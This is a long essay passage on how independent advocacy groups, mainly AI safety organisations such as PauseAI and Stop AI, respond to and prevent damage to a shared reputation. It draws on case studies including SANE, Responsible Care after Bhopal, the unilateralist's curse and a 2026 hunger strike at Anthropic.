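Silence doesn't always work. In 2009 an American peanut supplier caused a deadly salmonella outbreak, and sales of jarred peanut butter fell even though the jars weren't part of the recall. Arway reports that Peter Pan, which issued press releases and advertisements, lost 45 per cent of its sales, while Skippy said nothing and lost 54 per cent. A comparison of two brands isn't conclusive, especially as Peter Pan had gone through its own contamination crisis in 2007. That crisis gave shoppers a reason to suspect Peter Pan, and the brand could also point to specific changes it had made since then.

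Whether a public denial helps a group depends largely on how many people already suspect it. Suppose a denial raises trust in River Watch by 10 points among residents who had linked it to the break-in and lowers trust by 4 points among those who hadn't. If 10 per cent of residents had made the link, average trust falls by 2.6 points (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6). If 60 per cent had, it rises by 4.4 points. Average trust stays the same if about 29 per cent had.

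River Watch can choose whom it addresses, though. It can answer a reporter who asks about the culprits, or write privately to a foundation that knows the groups share an office. Elites are more likely than the public to have noticed such ties, so a denial may be sensible in a private letter even if publishing it would be unwise.

### The Austrian experiment

Condemning an offender is different from denying one's own guilt. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, tested whether moderate climate activists gain by criticising radicals. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, and adapted their materials from Simpson and colleagues' American climate experiment.

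Participants read about two invented groups, KlimaJetzt ("ClimateNow") and KlimaAlarm ("ClimateAlert"). KlimaJetzt used either peaceful or radical tactics. KlimaAlarm was always moderate, but it either endorsed what KlimaJetzt did or distanced itself. Each of the four conditions had about 350 people. The table gives average ratings of KlimaAlarm, with higher numbers more favourable. The last two columns show how much higher KlimaAlarm was rated when KlimaJetzt was radical instead of peaceful, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

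| Rating of KlimaAlarm | Endorsed peaceful group | Distanced itself from peaceful group | Endorsed radical group | Distanced itself from radical group | Gain when endorsing (d) | Gain when distancing (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 3.84 | 3.72 | 3.96 | 4.60 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Willingness to act for it | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.57 | 4.25 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Warmth | 4.43 | 4.05 | 4.61 | 5.16 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
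| Competence | 4.73 | 4.59 | 4.80 | 5.30 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Belief that others support it | 4.25 | 4.11 | 4.81 | 5.05 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ease about meeting its members | 4.72 | 4.57 | 4.98 | 5.39 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

Radical tactics by the other group clearly raised support for KlimaAlarm only if KlimaAlarm distanced itself. Otherwise, the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. When KlimaAlarm endorsed the radicals, the only clear gain was that people thought it had more support from others. Alongside a radical group, KlimaAlarm's support was 0.64 points higher, or about 0.35 standard deviations, when it distanced itself than when it endorsed the radicals.

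The researchers argue that when KlimaAlarm distanced itself, people saw it as less radical and therefore identified with it more. Participants' answers fit this explanation, but the researchers measured these opinions and didn't manipulate them. The sample matched Austria's adults fairly well on age, sex and region, although it included only 96 of the planned 176 women in the oldest group.

A bigger limitation is that KlimaAlarm always took a position, so the experiment shows that criticising radicals is better than praising them, but not that it is better than silence. For a rough comparison, Simpson and colleagues found a gain of about 0.14 for moderates in experiments where the description of the moderate group never changed. That lies between Austria's 0.07 for endorsement and 0.48 for distancing, which suggests that criticism adds something. But the two studies took place in different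 countries, and the difference may have other causes.

### How both results can hold

Reebok denied something customers hadn't asked about. In Austria, however, participants had just read about both climate groups together, so they already had the link in mind when KlimaAlarm commented. KlimaAlarm also criticised another group's behaviour instead of protesting its own innocence, so people had no new accusation to consider.

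The Austrian experiment also found a mild boomerang effect. When KlimaJetzt was peaceful, people rated KlimaAlarm as colder if it distanced itself from KlimaJetzt than if it endorsed it (4.05 against 4.43). This difference was statistically significant, though support didn't fall significantly. People apparently disliked an attack on a group that had done nothing wrong. River Watch could therefore gain by condemning the break-in but lose goodwill if it also attacked every group more radical than itself.

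Audiences outside the experiment are harder to win over. In Germany, Luisa Neubauer of Fridays for Future publicly criticised Last Generation's road blockades and warned that some protests could "scare people and policymakers off", according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future criticise radical tactics of Last Generation climate activists*. Yet Mayrhofer and colleagues found that comments about Fridays for Future on right-leaning news sites became less favourable after coverage of Last Generation. Many of those sites' readers may never have seen Neubauer's criticism, whereas every participant in the experiment read KlimaAlarm's position. Readers who did see the criticism may have thought that Neubauer objected to the blockades only because they didn't work.

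### SANE's ban on communists

A group gives up more by expelling someone than by issuing a statement, and the American campaign against nuclear testing shows what expulsion can and can't achieve. In May 1960, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) was to hold a large rally at Madison Square Garden in New York. Days before it, Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, began investigating whether communists had infiltrated SANE's New York branches. The Senate's internal security subcommittee summoned one of the rally's organisers, who wouldn't answer its questions about communism. SANE's chairman, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, dismissed the organiser.

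SANE then barred communists from membership. According to Pace University's account, which dates the rally a year too late, the leaders wanted the American establishment to take them seriously and chose to exclude communists rather than risk the whole organisation's reputation. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1961 that in November SANE had ended the charters of its New York groups and set up new neighbourhood committees.

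SANE's leaders had a better argument for excluding Communists than respectability. SANE wanted both superpowers to stop nuclear testing, and a loyal Communist Party member was likely to excuse Soviet tests. Cousins said the membership ban covered anyone who wasn't free to judge other countries by the standards they applied to the United States. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, SANE could condemn it without its members fighting over whether to do so.

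Critics such as the pacifist A. J. Muste thought SANE had let a hostile senator decide who could campaign for peace. Dodd had not shown that communists controlled the organisation, and the people the ban excluded had not committed sabotage or fraud in SANE's name. Giving in might also encourage more accusations, since it suggested the first was right.

SANE lost part of its base over the policy. Many New York groups resented having to apply for new charters, and some refused and left. The chemist Linus Pauling, the movement's most famous scientist, withdrew his support, and Robert Gilmore, a leading pacifist, resigned from the board. It is uncertain how many ordinary members followed them, so nobody can compare the total loss with whatever SANE gained.

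The ban didn't end the accusations. In March 1961 SANE's political director, Sanford Gottlieb, answered new charges from Senator James Eastland, the subcommittee's chairman, by saying that SANE had dealt with the problem in November. The historian H. Stuart Hughes, one of SANE's sponsors, told the Crimson that the committee's motive was "to discredit the whole peace and disarmament movement". If Hughes was right, no expulsion could have satisfied the senators. But SANE now had a specific answer for less hostile journalists and potential supporters, and prominent academics were willing to defend it publicly.

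Later events offer some support for the leaders' view. Cousins carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev before the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Kennedy could hardly have used the head of an organisation that the US government considered communist. But Cousins was a well-known editor, and the Vatican also backed his first trip to see Khrushchev, so he might have become a go-between even if his organisation had not banned communists.

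Women Strike for Peace, founded in 1961, by contrast refused to screen its members for communists. When a House committee questioned some of them in December 1962, their good-humoured answers made the committee look foolish in much of the press. Such investigations were less frightening by then, but the case shows that a peace group could survive the accusation without a purge. SANE's ban was defensible as a rule about its purpose, but SANE adopted it just after a senator demanded one, which made it look like obedience.

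### PauseAI's break with the founders of Stop AI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to break the law in protest, which PauseAI doesn't allow. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman, and the two founded Stop AI. The expulsion came well before Kirchner's alleged threats in November 2025 and the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, when PauseAI had little to gain from giving up two committed activists. It was therefore better evidence of the group's principles than an expulsion after those events would have been.

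The break also had drawbacks. Anyone who hears about it learns that Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. A shared past may be one reason the peaceful group in the fracking experiment by Dasch and colleagues gained no significant support. PauseAI also lost any influence it had over the two men. We can't know whether Kirchner would have behaved differently inside an organisation that forbade lawbreaking or would have caused trouble there.

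Stop AI itself later broke with both founders. It says it removed them in 2025, but UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes and still had ties to the group. According to Futurism, he took part in a March 2026 protest called Stop the AI Race, which Stop AI also joined. Attending the same public protest doesn't make him a member, and nobody has accused him of threatening people. Still, an outsider who hears that Stop AI removed him and then sees both at one protest may doubt how complete the separation was.

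### The statements after the attack on Altman's home

PauseAI had good reason to respond in April 2026 because commentators were already calling the accused man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a "PauseAI activist". A denial was therefore unlikely to be what made people suspect a link. Some of the two groups' statements were much easier to check than others.

| Claim | How well outsiders could check it |
|---|---|
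| PauseAI: he posted 34 messages and received one warning | Well. The server was public, and police could obtain its records. |
| PauseAI: he had no role, joined no campaigns, attended no events and received no support | Partly. One photograph or payment would disprove it, but nothing could fully prove it. |
| PauseAI: it condemns all violence | Not at all, as a claim about what its members privately think. Its existing rules are better evidence. |
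| Stop AI: he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and was told yes | Well, for anyone with a copy of the forum. |
| Stop AI: it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism" | Partly. Kirchner's alleged assault makes it harder to believe, though a founder can break a group's rules. |

The specific claims were worth more because the groups took a risk by making them. If police had found a thirty-fifth message that called for murder, PauseAI would have looked far worse than if it had said only that it barely knew the man. We also learn more from the warning moderators gave him before the attack than from the ban they imposed afterwards, when he was already in custody and any group would have banned him.

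PauseAI weakened its statement by using it to argue for its own cause. It accused critics of opportunism and wrote that most people already agreed that advanced AI development should be paused. In the AI Policy Institute's poll two months later, support for banning more powerful AI fell far below half once voters could choose mandatory safety standards instead. A pause isn't quite the same as a ban, but the claim about public opinion was doubtful and didn't belong alongside a careful count of messages. The claim also gave critics a reason to call PauseAI opportunistic.

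In her own denial, Elmore pointed out that Moreno-Gama had used the global PauseAI server, not the channels where PauseAI US organises its volunteers. The two are separate organisations, so this further distinction was relevant, but many readers probably had trouble telling even PauseAI from Stop AI. Goldman described them as "two anti-AI groups with similar names" and covered both in one article.

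That article is the best sign that the statements had some effect. It repeated the number of messages, Stop AI's account of the forum exchange and both groups' insistence that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. Readers therefore got the groups' version along with the accusation, which might not have happened if the groups had kept silent. No published poll or experiment seems to have compared people who read the statements with people who didn't, so the effect on opinion is unknown.

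The statements didn't persuade Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who told Goldman that "the people fueling AI panic" were avoiding responsibility. Her complaint was that warnings of extinction radicalise people. Denying membership can't answer that, even with proof that Moreno-Gama had never spoken to an organiser. A group accused in this way can instead show that it discourages violence, or change how it talks about the danger.

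AI safety groups that nobody had connected to Moreno-Gama had less reason to make a public statement. A university laboratory that announced it had never met him would have been in Reebok's position, and readers might have wondered why it needed to say so. It could safely answer a journalist or a worried funder who asked.

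## How independent groups can prevent a failure that harms them all

Even if River Watch responds well to a break-in, it would have been better off without one. But it controls only its own members, and a movement of independent groups tends to take more risks than is good for it, for two reasons.

One is the number of groups. Suppose a movement has 20, and each has a 3 per cent chance in any year of doing something that damages them all. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one damaging act is:

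1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%

The total risk would fall only to 44 per cent if one group made itself perfectly safe, but to 26 per cent if all 20 halved their risk.

The other reason is that the group that takes a risk bears only part of the harm. Suppose a road blockade brings Dam Alarm publicity and new members worth 1 unit, but loses the movement goodwill worth 5. If the loss falls equally on 20 groups, Dam Alarm loses only 0.25 and has a net gain of 0.75, while the movement as a whole has a net loss of 4. Herders overgraze a shared pasture for the same reason, since each keeps all the profit from an extra cow and bears only part of the damage. The movement's equivalent of the pasture is a reputation commons, a shared reputation that any of the separate organisations can damage but none controls.

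A penalty can correct the second problem. Dam Alarm would leave the road open if blocking it would lead a funder to withdraw a grant worth more than 0.75. Penalties work less well on people who already care about the whole movement but have misjudged what will help it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that well-meaning people will do harmful things too often if any one of them can act alone. They give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have released rabbits and hadn't, but one person misjudging the risk was enough to cause the harm.

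In their model, each of N people estimates how much an act would benefit everyone. Each estimate equals the true value, V, plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one person acts is:

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the act is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the act is a good idea. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with 20 it is 97 per cent. Nobody in the model is selfish, and people are as likely to underestimate the act's value as to overestimate it. The harmful act happens because the most optimistic person decides whether it goes ahead, and the highest of 20 estimates is usually too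 high.

The model assumes that errors are independent, that the act is worth the same whoever does it, and that anyone can do it alone. The first assumption doesn't fit a close-knit movement well. People who read the same arguments make the same mistakes, so there would be fewer lone acts than the model predicts, but asking a colleague would also catch fewer errors. The second assumption fails for a resignation like Jacob Coxon's, which drew attention because he worked at Anthropic. The third fits a protest or a leak, but not the firing of Sam Altman, which needed four votes.

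Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone do so less often, just enough to cancel the excess action that results when each decides independently. They suggest three ways to follow it, one of which is to share information and reasoning before anyone acts. Another is for each person to correct their estimate of the act's value by assuming that they are the most optimistic in the group, since their decision matters only if everybody else has declined. In one version of the model, four people should each act only if their estimate is above 1 instead of above 0, which reduces the chance of the harmful act from 50 to 9 per cent.

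The third way is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, for example by following the law, holding a vote or acting on a guess of how a vote would go. Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic person would help, even an arbitrary one such as letting the tallest person decide. The table applies the model to five groups.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful act (value −1) happens | Chance that a useful act (value +1) happens |
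|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 58% | More than 99% |
| One group chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | Less than 0.1% | 42% |

A majority vote does well at both preventing harmful acts and allowing useful ones. Requiring everyone to agree almost eliminates harmful acts, but it also blocks most useful ones, because the most pessimistic group decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse and give vetoes at the United Nations Security Council as an example.

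Some professions have managed to hold back as a group. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for restarting the work.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

The best evidence that separate organisations can protect a shared reputation comes from the chemical industry. On 3 December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers and the public came to fear American chemical companies that had nothing to do with the leak. In 1989 their trade association launched Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt codes on safety, pollution and openness with local communities.

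Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each one, they measured how much the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days, compared with what the wider market would predict. The figures are for companies in the same part of the industry as the one that had the accident.

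| Period | Other companies' loss after an average accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

After Bhopal, an ordinary accident harmed bystander companies more than three times as much as before. The companies that had the accidents lost about 1.4 per cent on average over the whole 20 years, so in the late 1980s a bystander could lose almost as much as the company that had the accident.

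An accident at a Responsible Care member did less harm to other companies, including those that had never joined, but members got no extra protection against other companies' accidents. Barnett and King think members' accidents did less harm because members had opened their plants to visitors and helped one another answer questions after an accident, so outsiders had less reason to see each accident as a sign of hidden dangers. They did not measure how much members communicated, though.

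The evidence also covers only one disaster, Bhopal, and one industry program, Responsible Care, so something else that changed around 1990 could explain the recovery. The researchers checked whether concern about Bhopal had simply faded over time and found no significant sign of it, but fading concern is hard to separate from the program's effect. Share prices also reflect both the blame investors assign and the regulation they expect.

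If the benefit is real, it makes other groups harder to recruit to such a programme, because outsiders get the same protection as members without paying for the visits and paperwork.

### Better conduct or better appearances

A programme can make the public less suspicious without making anyone safer. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared the emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care up to 1996. Members cut their pollution no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members reported on their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

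A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), was even less favourable, estimating that members' plants produced 15.9 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members.

The same two economists found that the programme did reduce accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), their main method gives 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method gives only 0.66 fewer, which would be a fall of about 15 per cent from the same starting rate. These estimates differ so much that the size of the effect is very uncertain. Perhaps members worked harder on accidents than on pollution because the news covers explosions but not slight increases in pollution. If so, a movement's code might prevent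 only the failures that journalists notice.

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to undergo outside inspection. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that this had no significant effect on accidents, and *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear effect on emissions. One possible reason is that the original codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company had a waste-reduction plan even if the plan achieved nothing.

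The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, gives a more favourable account. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut emissions of hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. This is little evidence that the programme works unless non-members cut theirs by less.

Self-regulation has worked better where members had something to lose. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to a document published by the US nuclear regulator (NRC), INPO has ample authority to press individual members to change. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed findings about a member to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They conclude that voluntary codes may need "informed outsiders" who can find out what members do and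 punish them.

Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, reach a similar conclusion from a much older case, the New York Clearing House Association, which helped limit the spread of distrust between banks during financial panics. They credit its success partly to its formal powers to inspect, punish and exclude members, and partly to the bankers having cooperated before and knowing one another well. AI safety groups are also a close-knit community, but no organization has such powers over them.

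### What AI safety groups could do

Four measures follow from this research, and each needs somebody to enforce it.

| Measure | Who could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation before risky public actions | A group's own board, or a funder that makes it a condition of grants | Groups can ask only their friends |
| Published standards of conduct | An outside auditor who publishes breaches, backed by funders | A code without penalties attracts groups that want cover |
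| Separate names and finances | Trademark courts, charity regulators and financial auditors | It costs more and does nothing to prevent the failure itself |
| Visible individual records | Employers, funders and journalists | False accusations, and the threat of libel suits |

Groups can consult each other without holding a vote. A group planning a blockade, or a forecast that names a date, could ask one or two groups that would share the blame and go ahead only if they agreed. In the earlier model with 20 groups, the chance that at least one commits the harmful act falls from 97 to 40 per cent if each needs one other group's independent agreement, and to 8 per cent if each needs two. A useful act would almost certainly still happen, provided that any of the 20 groups could do it. The real benefit would be smaller, because these figures assume that advisers' mistakes are independent and that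 no group keeps asking until somebody says yes.

Consultation also puts the adviser at risk. If River Watch hears about Dam Alarm's plan and raises no objection, it can no longer say it wasn't involved. Groups should therefore ask for advice about lawful actions that may backfire, and forbid violence and sabotage outright.

A published standard could commit a group to attach probabilities to its warnings, disclose its funders and let someone from outside investigate complaints against its leaders. Its main value is that the group writes it before anything goes wrong, as PauseAI did with its rules against violence. The experience of Responsible Care suggests that the standard should name specific results and penalties. For example, a promise to investigate every complaint within 60 days and publish the outcome is easier to check than a promise to take complaints seriously.

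Separate names and finances limit the harm after a failure. Journalists confuse PauseAI with Stop AI, and FTX's collapse hurt many groups at once because they shared a donor. A group with its own name, accounts and several funders would be easier to tell apart from the group that failed and more likely to survive losing a funder. However, separation makes it harder for groups to consult each other, and small groups share offices to save money.

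Visible records let an audience blame the right person. In Tirole's model, trust recovers sooner when funders can recognise past offenders. A forecaster's record could list every public prediction with its probability and outcome. A misconduct record might list only complaints that an independent investigator had upheld, since an open list of accusations could ruin innocent people. Such a record might have helped the people who took Bankman-Fried's money, because they had no obvious way to learn that his former colleagues had reportedly given warnings.

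None of the four would restrain someone who belongs to none of the groups, such as the man accused of firebombing Altman's home. In the curse's terms, N includes everyone who has heard the warning and could act on it, which is far more than 20.

### The case against restraint

Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, is the standard example of someone who was right not to conform. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and concede that following their principle might have made history worse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession.

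They answer that we may remember the people who were right to act alone and forget those who were wrong. An imaginary vote could also include the citizens affected by the war as well as the officials who knew about the papers. And if people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, the curse might have helped by pushing them closer to the right amount of independence. But that last answer is also a reason not to add more caution now to any movement that is already timid. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that people wrongly treat the curse as applying to everyone. Someone who has already allowed for possibly being the most optimistic person in the group doesn't need to defer a second time.

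Speaking out can also be the better choice. Suppose members of a movement want to issue ten alarming warnings. Nine are false and would each do the movement 5 units of harm, and one is true and would prevent 100 units. A rule that stops all ten prevents 45 units of harm but allows 100. Second opinions also burden a whistleblower much more than a campaign group, because nobody else can make the whistleblower's disclosure. In the earlier model, having two advisers lowers the chance that a single insider goes ahead with a useful act from 84 to 60 per cent.

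Restraint also tends to protect the people in charge. A norm against embarrassing the movement helps a leader who has something to hide, and the person who reports misconduct can look like the cause of the damage. Bankman-Fried, who later became effective altruism's worst scandal, was its most famous success in 2021, so anyone who worried only about the movement's image then had a reason to keep quiet about him.

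Enforcement by funders has its own danger, because a group that depends on Coefficient Giving can't easily ignore that funder's views on which protests are responsible. If donors with a reported stake in Anthropic decided who could protest against the company, outsiders would be right to object, even if every decision were fair. Enforcement by several funders, or by an auditor none of them appoints, would be safer.

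In a 2021 essay, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, distinguished managing public relations from protecting a good name. Managing public relations involves guessing what others will dislike and avoiding it, which can mean hiding the truth. People protect a good name by keeping to fixed standards, such as paying debts and keeping promises, whoever is watching. Applied to the four measures, this distinction favours rules about conduct over rules about opinions. A ban on violence or a requirement to publish accounts would suppress very few true warnings, whereas requiring researchers to clear their estimates of extinction risk with colleagues could suppress many.

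This doesn't resolve every case. Ellsberg broke a promise of secrecy, and most people who admire him think he was right to.

### The hunger strike at Anthropic

In November 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender started posting daily updates on 23 November and wants the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. Callender also demanded that Anthropic stop all AI training and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. They include a warning that "AI might kill everyone".

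The strike followed a protest by AI researchers and local people at the same building on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). Several people joined Callender in skipping a Thanksgiving meal. But *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), published on the tenth day of the strike, describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

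People who agree about the danger can disagree about tactics because they expect it at different times, and that gap can look like hypocrisy. Suppose a drastic protest gains 3 units of pressure now but loses the movement 1 unit of influence each year afterward. Someone who thinks the important decisions will all come within two years counts a loss of 2 and goes ahead. Someone who expects them to be spread over ten years counts a loss of 10 and holds back, even if both agree on every fact about public opinion.

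A short deadline doesn't always favour drastic action, though. If the next two years are decisive, influence in those years is worth more than usual, and the movement has no time to repair a mistake. If a unit of influence is worth five times as much then, the loss rises from 2 to 10, and the first person should hold back as well. The disagreement is then about whether a few officials who would listen to a respectable movement matter more than the attention a drastic protest attracts.

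Unlike the break-in at the dam, which benefited Dam Alarm and left most of the harm to others, the hunger strike puts most of the physical risk on the strikers. It is also peaceful, and research on disruptive tactics gives little reason to expect serious harm to separate, well-known groups. The bigger risk to other AI safety groups is that a striker dies or younger sympathisers copy the protest, because critics already accuse the movement of driving anxious people to extremes.

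Callender wanted to use Anthropic's reputation against it. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quotes the remark that it "would be bad press for Anthropic" if the strike had to last more than 40 days, and reports that OpenAI could be the next target. No AI safety group has the authority to call off a protest like this, so each can only decide whether to endorse it. A group that shares the striker's fear can say so publicly while urging the striker to eat.
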